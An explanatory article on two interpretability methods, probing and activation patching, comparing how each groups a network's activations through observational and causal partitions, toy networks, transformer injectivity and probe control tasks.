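# Probing and activation patching: grouping a network's activations by what they predict and by what they change

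## What are probing and activation patching?

Probing and activation patching are two methods for studying the inside of an artificial neural network, the kind of program that underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. These numbers have no labels because they get their meaning from training, not from a programmer. In probing, a researcher studies what the numbers predict without changing the network. In activation patching, the researcher replaces some of the numbers partway through the calculation and observes how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise divides the field's techniques into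 those that observe the internal state without altering it and those that modify it and measure the change in the output.

### From a prompt to next-token scores

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer first splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token occupies one position in the sequence, and the model looks up a vector for it, a list of numbers called an embedding. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

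The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so what the model has computed at "Eiffel" can change the vector at "Tower". In models that write text from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately, so positions exchange information only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a "zero-layer" transformer, which has an embedding step and an output step but no layers between them. It can only guess the next token from the present one, for instance "Obama" after "Barack".

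Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector at a position. Each adds its own output to it:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part takes the old state as input, and the MLP takes the old state plus the attention output. The running vector at a position is called that position's residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies this rule layer by layer to show that the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. (Like most accounts, it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Information that a layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, even if no later layer uses it.

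A single residual stream with plain addition is still the standard picture, but some recent models differ. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four parallel streams. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews a design that weights the earlier outputs by their content before summing them.

After the last layer, the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The model predicts a next token at every position, but only the prediction at the final position is for the token that follows the prompt. To produce longer text, the program appends the chosen token and runs the model again.

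An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one internal location, called a site, while processing one input. A site may be the residual stream at a given layer and position, or the output of a single component such as one MLP. It may also be a subspace of either, which includes only the part of the vector that lies along a few chosen directions. The activation at a site changes from prompt to prompt, and the set of all vectors that could occur there is the site's activation space.

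### Training a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a network's activations. To build one, a researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activation at a chosen site for each input, and pairs it with a label such as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". The researcher then fits the probe to these pairs. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network's weights, so the network still computes what it did before.

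The usual choice is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no label it multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of "yes" = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means finding the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize the prediction error on the labelled examples. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) fits a probe this way to the activation at the last token of each sentence, and adds a penalty on large weights to discourage the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. A flat boundary divides the space into a "yes" side and a "no" side.

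A probe should be judged by its accuracy on examples that weren't used to fit it, and those examples need to be chosen with care. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe had to identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into the model's activations. For one set of experiments, they grouped the trials by text passage before splitting them into training and test sets. This prevents a probe from scoring well merely because it was trained on the same passage.

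Linear probes date to work by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016. They take little enough compute that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) develops them, along with more complex probes, for Google's deployed models. If a probe succeeds, the label is decodable from the activation, meaning that a probe of that kind can recover it. Barez and colleagues stress that this doesn't establish whether the network uses the information.

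### Replacing an activation

Activation patching goes under several other names, among them interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda set out the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide. In outline:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs.
2. Run the model on one of them, the source prompt, and save its activations.
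3. Run the model on the other, the target prompt, but at the chosen site put in the saved activation from the source run. Everything after that site then works from the replacement.
4. Compare the output with what the target prompt gives when left alone.

Usually the experimenter repeats this over many sites, layer by layer and position by position, to find where a replacement makes a difference.

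An older way to intervene is to set an activation to zero, but this removes everything the activation carried, so the result can't show which part mattered. Patching is more selective because the two prompts share most of their content, and the replacement disturbs only what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the sites that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence identifies the sites that process the language, but it may miss those that recall facts, since they may do the same thing in both runs. A patching result always concerns the difference between two prompts, so a badly chosen pair can give a clear result about something the researcher didn't mean to study.

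The output of a patched run generally falls somewhere between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, so experimenters need a scale to measure how far the patch moved it. They usually use the logit difference, which is the score of the source run's answer minus the score of the target run's answer. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −4 on the target prompt and +5 on the source prompt, and a patch raises the target run's difference to +2. The patch has then covered six of the nine units, or two thirds of the distance.

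The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" avoids a distortion that comes with reporting the probability of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by changes that raise both logits equally, such as a general push towards city names. However, a patch that merely breaks the model will lower the logit for the favoured answer, "Rome", and so shift the difference towards "Paris" even though the logit for "Paris" has not risen. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

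### One pair of prompts through both methods

A competent model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", for example. The site in this example is the residual stream at the final position, the word "in", after a middle layer.

Two prompts are too few to train a probe, so the researcher adds more of the same form, covering many sights in each city. The researcher records the activation at "in" for every prompt, labels it "Paris" or "Rome", fits the probe's weights, and tests the probe on sights that were not in the training set. If it classifies nearly all of them correctly, activations at this site predict the city. Patching needs only the original two prompts. The researcher saves the activation at "in" from the Eiffel Tower run, uses it to replace the activation at "in" in the Colosseum run, and measures the resulting logit difference between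 "Paris" and "Rome".

At the two ends of the stack, the architecture alone determines the outcome. Before the first layer, the vector at "in" is the embedding of "in" regardless of which landmark came earlier (ignoring any position information), so a probe can't predict the city from it and patching it changes nothing. After the last layer, the next-token scores depend only on this vector, so replacing it fully reproduces the source run's output. A probe should also find the city easily there, since the model is about to name it. For the layers in between, the outcome has to be determined by experiment.

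Lincroft and colleagues examined the activation at the position of "Tower" after layer 20, in the middle of a model. They first read it with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding step early and needs no training. "France" was the top-ranked token and "Paris" was third. They then moved the activation into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", at the same layer, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". So the activation both indicated the place and was enough, in that context, to change the answer. Had the answer stayed the same, they would have concluded that the relevant information lay elsewhere. That would be right as long as "elsewhere" includes copies, because attention may already have carried the information from "Tower" to a later position that the patch does not reach.

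A probe's label can be the model's own output rather than a fact about the world. *For What Reason?* (2026) applies both methods to sentences that a model must complete with "able" or "unable", and its probe predicts which word the model will choose. Because the probe and the patch then both concern the model's output, they can be compared directly.

### Sorting things into groups

The comparison uses the idea of a partition, which is a way of sorting a set's members into non-empty groups so that each member belongs to exactly one group. Grouping members that are the same in some respect always produces a partition. For example, sorting a pack of cards by suit gives four groups, and sorting it by colour gives two.

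Colour is coarser than suit because each colour group is a union of suit groups. The red cards, for example, are the hearts and diamonds together. Suit is finer than colour, so a card's suit determines its colour, but its colour leaves two possible suits. In many pairs of partitions, neither is coarser than the other. Rank and colour are one such pair, because the four kings include both red and black cards, and the red cards include every rank.

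Activations at a site can be grouped by what they predict or by what they change. Two activations belong together under the first rule if they predict the same output, and under the second if putting either one into the network has the same effect on the output. Probing is a way to study the first grouping, and activation patching is a way to study the second.

### Seeing and setting

Grouping activations by what they predict can give different groups from grouping them by what they change, even though activations are part of the machinery that produces the output. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014), a paper on how images cause behaviour, introduced the definitions of both groupings and uses a barometer to illustrate the difference. A barometer predicts the weather very well, but moving its needle does not change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia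 of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the standard explanation that air pressure affects both the reading and the storm, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. If an experimenter sets the dial at random, the correlation disappears. It would remain if the experimenter checked the air pressure first and set the dial to match, so a proper test must set the dial independently of the pressure.

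Statisticians mark the difference by writing "do" for a value that someone has set and omitting it for a value that someone has merely seen. In this notation, which *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) applies to the same instrument, the finding is

P(weather | do(reading = *y*)) = P(weather)

for any reading *y*, whereas P(weather | reading = *y*) does vary with *y*. Chalupka and colleagues add a twist. The sight of the needle may well cause a person to pack an umbrella, so the same reading is idle with respect to the weather and effective with respect to the umbrella. Whether something counts as a cause depends on the outcome in question.

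The prompt determines both a network's activations and its output, much as air pressure determines both a barometer's reading and the weather. An activation can therefore predict the output without affecting it. After the last layer, a probe may still be able to recover the city from the activation at "Tower". But no attention step remains to carry information from there to the final position, so patching that activation doesn't change the scores for the next word. Patching the same position after layer 20 did change them. When do activations that predict the same thing also have the same effect?

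## How does each method sort activations into groups?

Answering that question requires giving "predict the same thing" and "have the same effect" exact meanings. Chalupka and colleagues defined both for images and gave an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Horizontal and vertical bars

A person looks at a black-and-white image, and a particular neuron in their brain either fires strongly soon afterwards (T = 1) or does not (T = 0). Two hidden events, each with probability one half, determine what the image contains. One puts a horizontal bar somewhere in the image, which makes the neuron more likely to fire. The other puts in a vertical bar, which has no effect on the neuron, but this second event also affects the neuron by a route that doesn't involve the image. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, suggests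 imagining the second event as a nearby tree. Vertical bars then predict firing without causing it, much as a barometer reading predicts the weather.

With the probabilities from Chalupka's thesis, the neuron fires this often:

| Bars in the image | P(T = 1) when the image arises naturally | P(T = 1) when an experimenter supplies the image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
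| horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| both | 1 | 5/6 |

The middle column contains four different values, so it sorts the images into four groups. This is the observational partition, in which images *i* and *j* share a group if

P(T | I = *i*) = P(T | I = *j*).

The right-hand column has only two values. It gives the causal partition, in which *i* and *j* share a group if

P(T | do(I = *i*)) = P(T | do(I = *j*)).

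One causal group contains every image with a horizontal bar and the other contains every image without one.

The two columns differ because of the tree. Someone who comes across an image with only a vertical bar can infer that a tree is nearby, and the neuron fires with probability 1/3 when there is a tree but no horizontal bar. If an experimenter instead shows the same image regardless of what is outside, a tree is present only half the time. The neuron fires with probability 1/3 if there is a tree and never if there isn't, which averages to 1/6. The same calculation applies to an image with no bars, so those two images belong to one causal group.

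In general, with *h* standing for the hidden events,

P(T | I = *i*) = Σ P(T | *i*, *h*) × P(*h* | *i*)

P(T | do(I = *i*)) = Σ P(T | *i*, *h*) × P(*h*)

where each sum runs over all values of *h*. The two lines contain the same firing probabilities, P(T | *i*, *h*), and differ only in how they weight them. An image that arises naturally is evidence about the hidden events, so the first line uses their probabilities given the image. An image that an experimenter supplies is no evidence about them, so the second line uses their ordinary probabilities. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* writes "man" for this kind of manipulation and keeps "do" for interventions on features such as "contains a horizontal bar". Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, uses "do" for the images as well, and *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) confirms that seeing versus setting is the only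 difference between the two definitions.

A partition shows which probabilities are equal but not how large they are. The two partitions can therefore be the same even when seeing and setting give different probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues describe an example in which an image is either all black or all white, and a hidden event influences both the image and the response. Both partitions have the same two groups, black and white, but the hidden event still accounts for part of what the image predicts about the response.

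### From images to activations

In a network, the activation at a site takes the place of the image, and the model's output takes the place of the neuron's response. The prompt takes the place of the hidden events. It determines the activation, and it may also influence the output through a bypass, meaning any route that doesn't pass through the site. For a site A and an output T, the definitions become:

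- Activations *a* and *a*′ share a group in the observational partition if P(T | A = *a*) = P(T | A = *a*′).
- They share a group in the causal partition if P(T | do(A = *a*)) = P(T | do(A = *a*′)).

It may seem odd to speak of probabilities here. As Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, stresses, nothing inside the network is random, and a given prompt with a given intervention always leads to the same output. (A chatbot does pick its tokens partly at random, but only after the network has computed their scores.) Chance enters through the choice of prompt, so both definitions come down to counting prompts:

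- For P(T = *t* | A = *a*), collect the prompts that produce *a* at the site and find what share of them lead to the output *t*.
- For P(T = *t* | do(A = *a*)), run every prompt, overwrite the site with *a* each time, and find what share of the runs lead to *t*.

Both counts are averages of the output on a prompt when the site holds *a*, with each prompt weighted by how often it occurs. Ordinary runs that produce *a* fit this description too, because overwriting a site with the activation it already has changes nothing. The observational average covers only the prompts that produce *a* by themselves, while the causal average covers all prompts, including many that would have produced a different activation.

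Either method can group activations differently when the prompts change. Asiaee recommends stating which prompts each patching score averages over, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't extend to prompts outside the set tested.

The partitions also depend on what counts as the output. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* considered only responses that either occur or don't. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extended the definitions to outputs with many values by requiring the probabilities to match for every value. In a language model, two activations would then belong to the same group only if each token in the vocabulary had the same probability under both, and few pairs would qualify. Researchers usually measure something narrower, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

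Narrowing the output in this way can merge groups but never split them. The 2016 paper illustrates this with a simulated population of neurons. Horizontal bars in an image make half of the neurons fire together in a pulse, and vertical bars make the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, each with probability 0.8. If the output is the whole response, the images form four causal groups, one for each combination of bars. If the output is only the pulse, they form two, because vertical bars don't affect the pulse.

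### Probes for the output and probes for other properties

A probe can estimate P(T | A = *a*) only if its label is the model's output. In an example from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), researchers label each prompt by whether the model refuses to answer it, then use a probe to test whether the activations predict refusal. If the probe is accurate, activations to which it assigns the same probability belong to the same observational group.

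Many probes instead predict a property Z of the prompt, such as the part of speech of the word at the site's position. Such a probe estimates P(Z | A = *a*), which can sort the activations quite differently. An ideal part-of-speech probe would give the activations at "Tower" and "Colosseum" the same label because both words are nouns, although one prompt leads to "Paris" and the other to "Rome". In other sentences, a noun and a verb may lead to the same next word, but the probe would still give their activations different labels.

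Replacing an activation doesn't change the words of the prompt, so it doesn't change the part of speech, Z. P(Z | do(A = *a*)) is therefore the same for every *a*, and the causal partition with respect to Z puts every activation in a single group. Because this partition can't be usefully compared with a probe's partition by part of speech, patching should be compared with a probe that predicts the network's output.

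Even an output probe gives only an approximation. Different prompts rarely produce exactly the same activation, so a researcher can't just count how often each activation leads to each output. A linear probe avoids this problem by assigning similar probabilities to all activations that lie about equally far along its direction.

The researcher must then decide which probabilities count as equal, and a fixed tolerance doesn't work. If probabilities within 0.05 of each other count as equal, then 0.50 is grouped with 0.54 and 0.54 with 0.58, but 0.50 is not grouped with 0.58, so the groups are not well defined. Chalupka and colleagues instead use a clustering algorithm, which finds clumps in the data, and then merge clusters with similar probabilities. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) assumes that the number of groups is finite so that clustering can find them. For both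 experimental and observational data, the 2016 algorithm clusters images by their estimated probabilities alone, so images that look nothing alike can share a group.

Estimating the causal partition also takes many runs, since each activation needs an average over prompts. By a standard bound that Asiaee applies to such averages, 185 randomly chosen prompts are enough to estimate a share to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For the same confidence, 738 are enough to get within 0.05, though no finite sample can show that two averages are exactly equal.

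### One small network, wired four ways

Listing every case in a very small network gives both partitions exactly. Suppose a prompt consists of two bits, *u* and *v*, in that order, so the four possible prompts are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The site stores both bits, so each prompt has its own activation, labelled with the same two digits. A second route carries *u* around the site. All four prompts occur, and *u* is 1 in 70% of cases. The output T is a single bit, and the wiring determines how the network computes it. Wirings 3 and 4 use XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

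| Wiring | T | Observational groups | Causal groups, with P(T = 1) after setting the site | The causal partition is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *u* from the second route | {00, 01}, {10, 11} | {00, 01, 10, 11}: 0.7 | coarser |
| 2 | *v* from the site | {00, 10}, {01, 11} | {00, 10}: 0; {01, 11}: 1 | the same |
| 3 | *u* from the second route XOR *v* from the site | {00, 11}, {01, 10} | {00, 10}: 0.7; {01, 11}: 0.3 | neither coarser nor finer |
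| 4 | as in wiring 3, but only prompts with *u* = *v* occur | {00, 11} | {00}: 0.7; {11}: 0.3 | finer |

In Wiring 1, as with the barometer, the activation predicts the output but does not affect it. The site stores *u*, and the output equals *u*, so the prediction is perfect. But the network takes *u* from the second route, so T is 1 on 70% of prompts whatever the experimenter puts at the site. A probe for *v* would also succeed here, although the output does not depend on *v*. It would sort the activations into {00, 10} and {01, 11}, which matches neither partition.

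In wiring 2 the output depends only on the stored *v*. Activations with the same *v* predict the same output and produce it on every prompt, so a probe for the output and a patching experiment would give the same groups.

Here are the results for wiring 3 of putting each activation into a run on each prompt. Results in bold come from ordinary runs, in which the site keeps its own activation.

| Prompt | Site set to 00 | Site set to 01 | Site set to 10 | Site set to 11 |
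|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| P(T = 1), averaged over prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The bold entries give the observational partition, and the bottom row gives the causal one. Neither is a reliable guide to the other. Activations 00 and 11 both predict an output of 0, but setting the site to 00 makes the output 1 on 70% of prompts, while setting it to 11 does so on only 30%. Activations 00 and 10 predict opposite outputs but have the same effect, because they contain the same *v* and the network ignores the copy of *u* at the site.

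Wiring 4 keeps these connections but removes the prompts 01 and 10. Now *u* and *v* always agree, so the output is 0 on every prompt. Patching the activation from prompt 11 into a run on prompt 00 gives *u* = 0 on the second route and *v* = 1 at the site, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces, and the output becomes 1. The causal partition therefore separates the activations from 00 and 11, even though both predict an output of 0.

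Chalupka and colleagues also constructed examples in which the causal partition is coarser than the predictive one, finer than it, or neither. They proved that the causal partition is typically coarser, but their theorem doesn't guarantee this for a network like this one, in which nothing is random.

### Equal on average and equal on every prompt

The figures 0.7 and 0.3 in wiring 3 depend on how often *u* is 1 in the prompts. If *u* is 1 with probability *p*, setting the stored *v* to 0 makes the output 1 with probability *p*, and setting it to 1 makes the output 1 with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.5, every average in the bottom row is 0.5, and all four activations fall into one causal group.

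The four activations therefore have the same effect by definition, but changing the stored *v* still flips the output on every prompt. Changing it from 0 to 1 turns an output of 0 into 1 when *u* is 0, and an output of 1 into 0 when *u* is 1. The two changes are equally common, so they cancel in the average. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with the same structure. Alcohol appeared to promote infection with the bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to protect older people against it. With the right mix of ages, a study that reported only the average would show no effect of alcohol.

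A stricter definition rules out such cancelling. Two activations are equal on every prompt if, for each prompt that occurs, setting the site to either one gives the same output. In the table for wiring 3, this means their columns match in every row. The resulting groups are {00, 10} and {01, 11}. They stay the same for any *p* between 0 and 1 because they depend on which prompts occur, not on how often. Activations that are equal on every prompt are also equal on average, so the per-prompt partition is either finer than the causal partition or identical to it.

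Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction between the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts and its effect on one particular prompt. They regard claims about a single prompt as harder to support, because such claims concern what would have happened under an intervention nobody carried out. This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient on the same occasion. It is a much smaller obstacle with a network, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without a patch. Since the network is deterministic, any difference in the output must come from the patch.

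Ordinary pairwise patching tests whether two activations are equal on one prompt at a time. In the wiring 3 table, it compares the target prompt's own output with the entry in the same row for when the site holds the source prompt's activation. Different outputs show that the activations are not equal on every prompt, but matching outputs show only that they are equal on that target prompt. For example, if the network computed *u* AND *v*, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, changing the stored *v* would do nothing on prompts with *u* = 0 and would flip the output on prompts with *u* = 1. To test the causal partition itself, an experimenter would have to set the site to one fixed activation across a large sample of prompts, do the same with another activation, and compare the averages.

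Researchers usually patch between prompts that lead to different outputs, which here misses some activations that differ in effect. In wiring 3, this rule never pairs 00 with 11, which predict the same output but have different effects. In wiring 4, it leaves no pairs because every prompt has the same output. Patching between prompts with the same output would reveal these differences in effect in both wirings.

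Published patching results are often averages over many pairs, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. Whether opposite effects cancel in such an average depends on the score. According to Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, circuit studies often use the logit difference in favour of the correct answer, so the sign of the score depends on which answer is correct for the prompt. Asiaee then takes the share of the distance between the two unpatched runs that the patch covers, and calls it recovery:

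recovery = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

In wiring 3 with *p* = 0.5 and T itself as the score, patching source 01 into target 00 raises T from 0 to 1, so recovery is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1. Patching source 11 into target 10 lowers T from 1 to 0, so recovery is (0 − 1)/(0 − 1) = 1. The average recovery over these two pairs is 1, although the average change in T is zero. Averaging recovery therefore preserves effects that cancel in the causal partition. It can still hide variation between prompts, since a recovery of 0.5 on every pair gives the same average as full recovery on half of the pairs and none on the rest.

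In real models, an activation's effect can depend heavily on what the rest of the network is processing. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should end in "Mary". They paired 1,000 of these with altered versions in which no name occurs twice, and swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. For one head, using the original activation instead of the altered one raised the logit difference by an average of 2.575 when the rest of the model was processing the altered sentence, but by only 0.294 when the rest was processing the original.

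Vaidvanathan and colleagues also checked one of their averages against individual prompts. Replacing the outputs of 26 heads that earlier work had linked to the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads' outputs had the larger effect on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the averages give the wrong order for about one in seven.

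A head's effect doesn't always depend so much on its surroundings. Kadu and colleagues changed just one earlier head, in the same model and task, and measured how much this altered a later head's effect. In the median run, the effect changed by 2.62% of its typical size. Changing the whole prompt alters everything that reaches the output by paths around the later head, so this small change is compatible with the large one Vaidvanathan and colleagues found.

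## What does a successful probe show?

A probe trained to predict the model's output approximates the observational partition. But its formula limits which groupings it can produce, and training selects the one that best fits the data. The probe's groups can therefore differ from the observational partition however much training data is used.

### The groups a linear probe can draw

In wiring 3 of the small network above, the output is *u* XOR *v*, *u* is 1 on 70% of prompts, and the site stores both bits. Suppose that *v* is 1 on half of the prompts, independently of *u*, and that a linear probe predicts the output from the two stored bits. Knowing *u* alone doesn't help, because the output is equally likely to be *u* or its opposite. Knowing *v* alone helps somewhat, because the output is the opposite of *v* when *u* is 1, which it usually is.

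A linear probe adds a contribution from *u* to a contribution from *v*, so it can't represent a rule in which *v* reverses the meaning of *u*. It does best by ignoring *u* and giving an output of 1 a probability of 0.7 when *v* is 0 and 0.3 when *v* is 1, which makes it right 70% of the time. Its groups are {00, 10} and {01, 11}, whereas the observational groups are {00, 11} and {01, 10}. A probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so it could find the observational groups and predict every output correctly.

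The linear probe's groups are the same as the causal groups of wiring 3, with the same probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. This is a coincidence that depends on *v* being evenly split, but it means that a better probe can give groups that are further from the causal partition.

A probe's direction also depends on the prompts used to train it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains probes to separate true statements from false ones, then trains new probes on the same statements wrapped in control templates that don't ask about truth. In most layers, the new direction had a low cosine similarity to the original, meaning that the two were far from parallel. The new probes still transferred to other tasks about as well as the originals, so a probe's direction is not necessarily the single direction in which a model stores truth.

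### Different prompts, different activations

A probe's success would be more informative if the label could easily have been missing from the activation. At the end of a prompt, it almost never is. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a left-to-right transformer gives any two different prompts different final activations at their last tokens, with probability one. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective. The theorem has four main assumptions:

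- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series gives its exact value. This holds for the softmax function and for common MLP functions such as GELU and tanh.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

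The proof starts with two different prompts, *s* and *s*′, and treats the distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(*s*; θ) − r(*s*′; θ)‖²

Here r is the final activation at the last token, and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So one choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through to the end. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can copy the mismatched token to the last position.

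Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. The same holds for all pairs at once, because there are finitely many prompts and a finite union of sets with zero volume also has zero volume. Training could change this only by compressing a region of possible weights into the collision set. A gradient step can stretch and bend such a region, but Nikolaou and colleagues show that it can't flatten it to zero volume, except from a set of starting points that has zero volume.

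Someone can deliberately create collisions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that prompts that differ only in those tokens have identical activations. To look for collisions in trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from web text, Wikipedia and code, and made about 5 billion comparisons. They found no activations less than 10⁻⁶ apart, their threshold for a collision. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

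The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers.

Nor does the theorem cover every site. Before the first layer, the vector at "in" is the same for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the activation at "Tower" never depends on later words. But wherever each prompt has its own activation, every property of the prompt is a function of that activation, including its language, its length and the answer that the model will give. This is true even of an untrained network, since the theorem already holds for the initial weights. Whether such an activation "encodes" a property then has a trivial answer, unless the question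 specifies what kind of probe must be able to recover it. (Injectivity also matters for the theorem that links the two partitions, as a later section explains.)

Information that is recoverable in principle is not always easy to recover. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt token by token, but it needs the activations at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last activation alone to future work. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) applied a different search to GPT-2, also using activations at every position, taken from the last layer. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5%, but the search took 27.5 seconds per token.

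### Information that a probe can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information in a way that makes the kind of probe explicit. Its example is an intercepted enemy message in code. In classical information theory, the encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. Someone with limited computation can learn almost nothing from it.

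Let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. For each probe in V, take the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label Z. H_V(Z | A) is the lowest average that any probe in V can reach when it reads the activation A, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it can reach without A. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(A → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | A)

In the XOR example, with the output as the label, H_V(Z) is 1 bit because the output is equally often 0 and 1. The best linear probe lowers this to 0.88 bits, so the linearly usable information is 0.12 bits. For probes that can compute XOR, the usable information is the full 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information.

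Processing can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. This makes sense of the common finding that a property is easier to decode in later layers. The prompt already contained the property, and the layers put it into a form a simple probe can read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same definition to compare representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

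Researchers have to estimate usable information from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues show that the possible error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and that richer families need more examples because they overfit more easily.

### Control tasks

A powerful probe may succeed because it has learned the labelling itself, with little help from the way the network organises its activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep that label wherever the word appears. If "dog" gets label 12, it has label 12 in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Because most words in the test set also occur in the training set, a probe that memorises well will score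 well. Hewitt and Liang then define

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

They probed ELMo, a pre-transformer language model, on two tasks. The first was to choose a word's part of speech from 45 tags. The second was to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically, as "dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked". In the control version of the second task, each word is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Because the second task involves pairs of words, they used a bilinear probe, which multiplies two activations together, instead of the linear one.

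| Task | Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it memorised random labels far better. Hewitt and Liang found that giving the MLP a much smaller hidden layer raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

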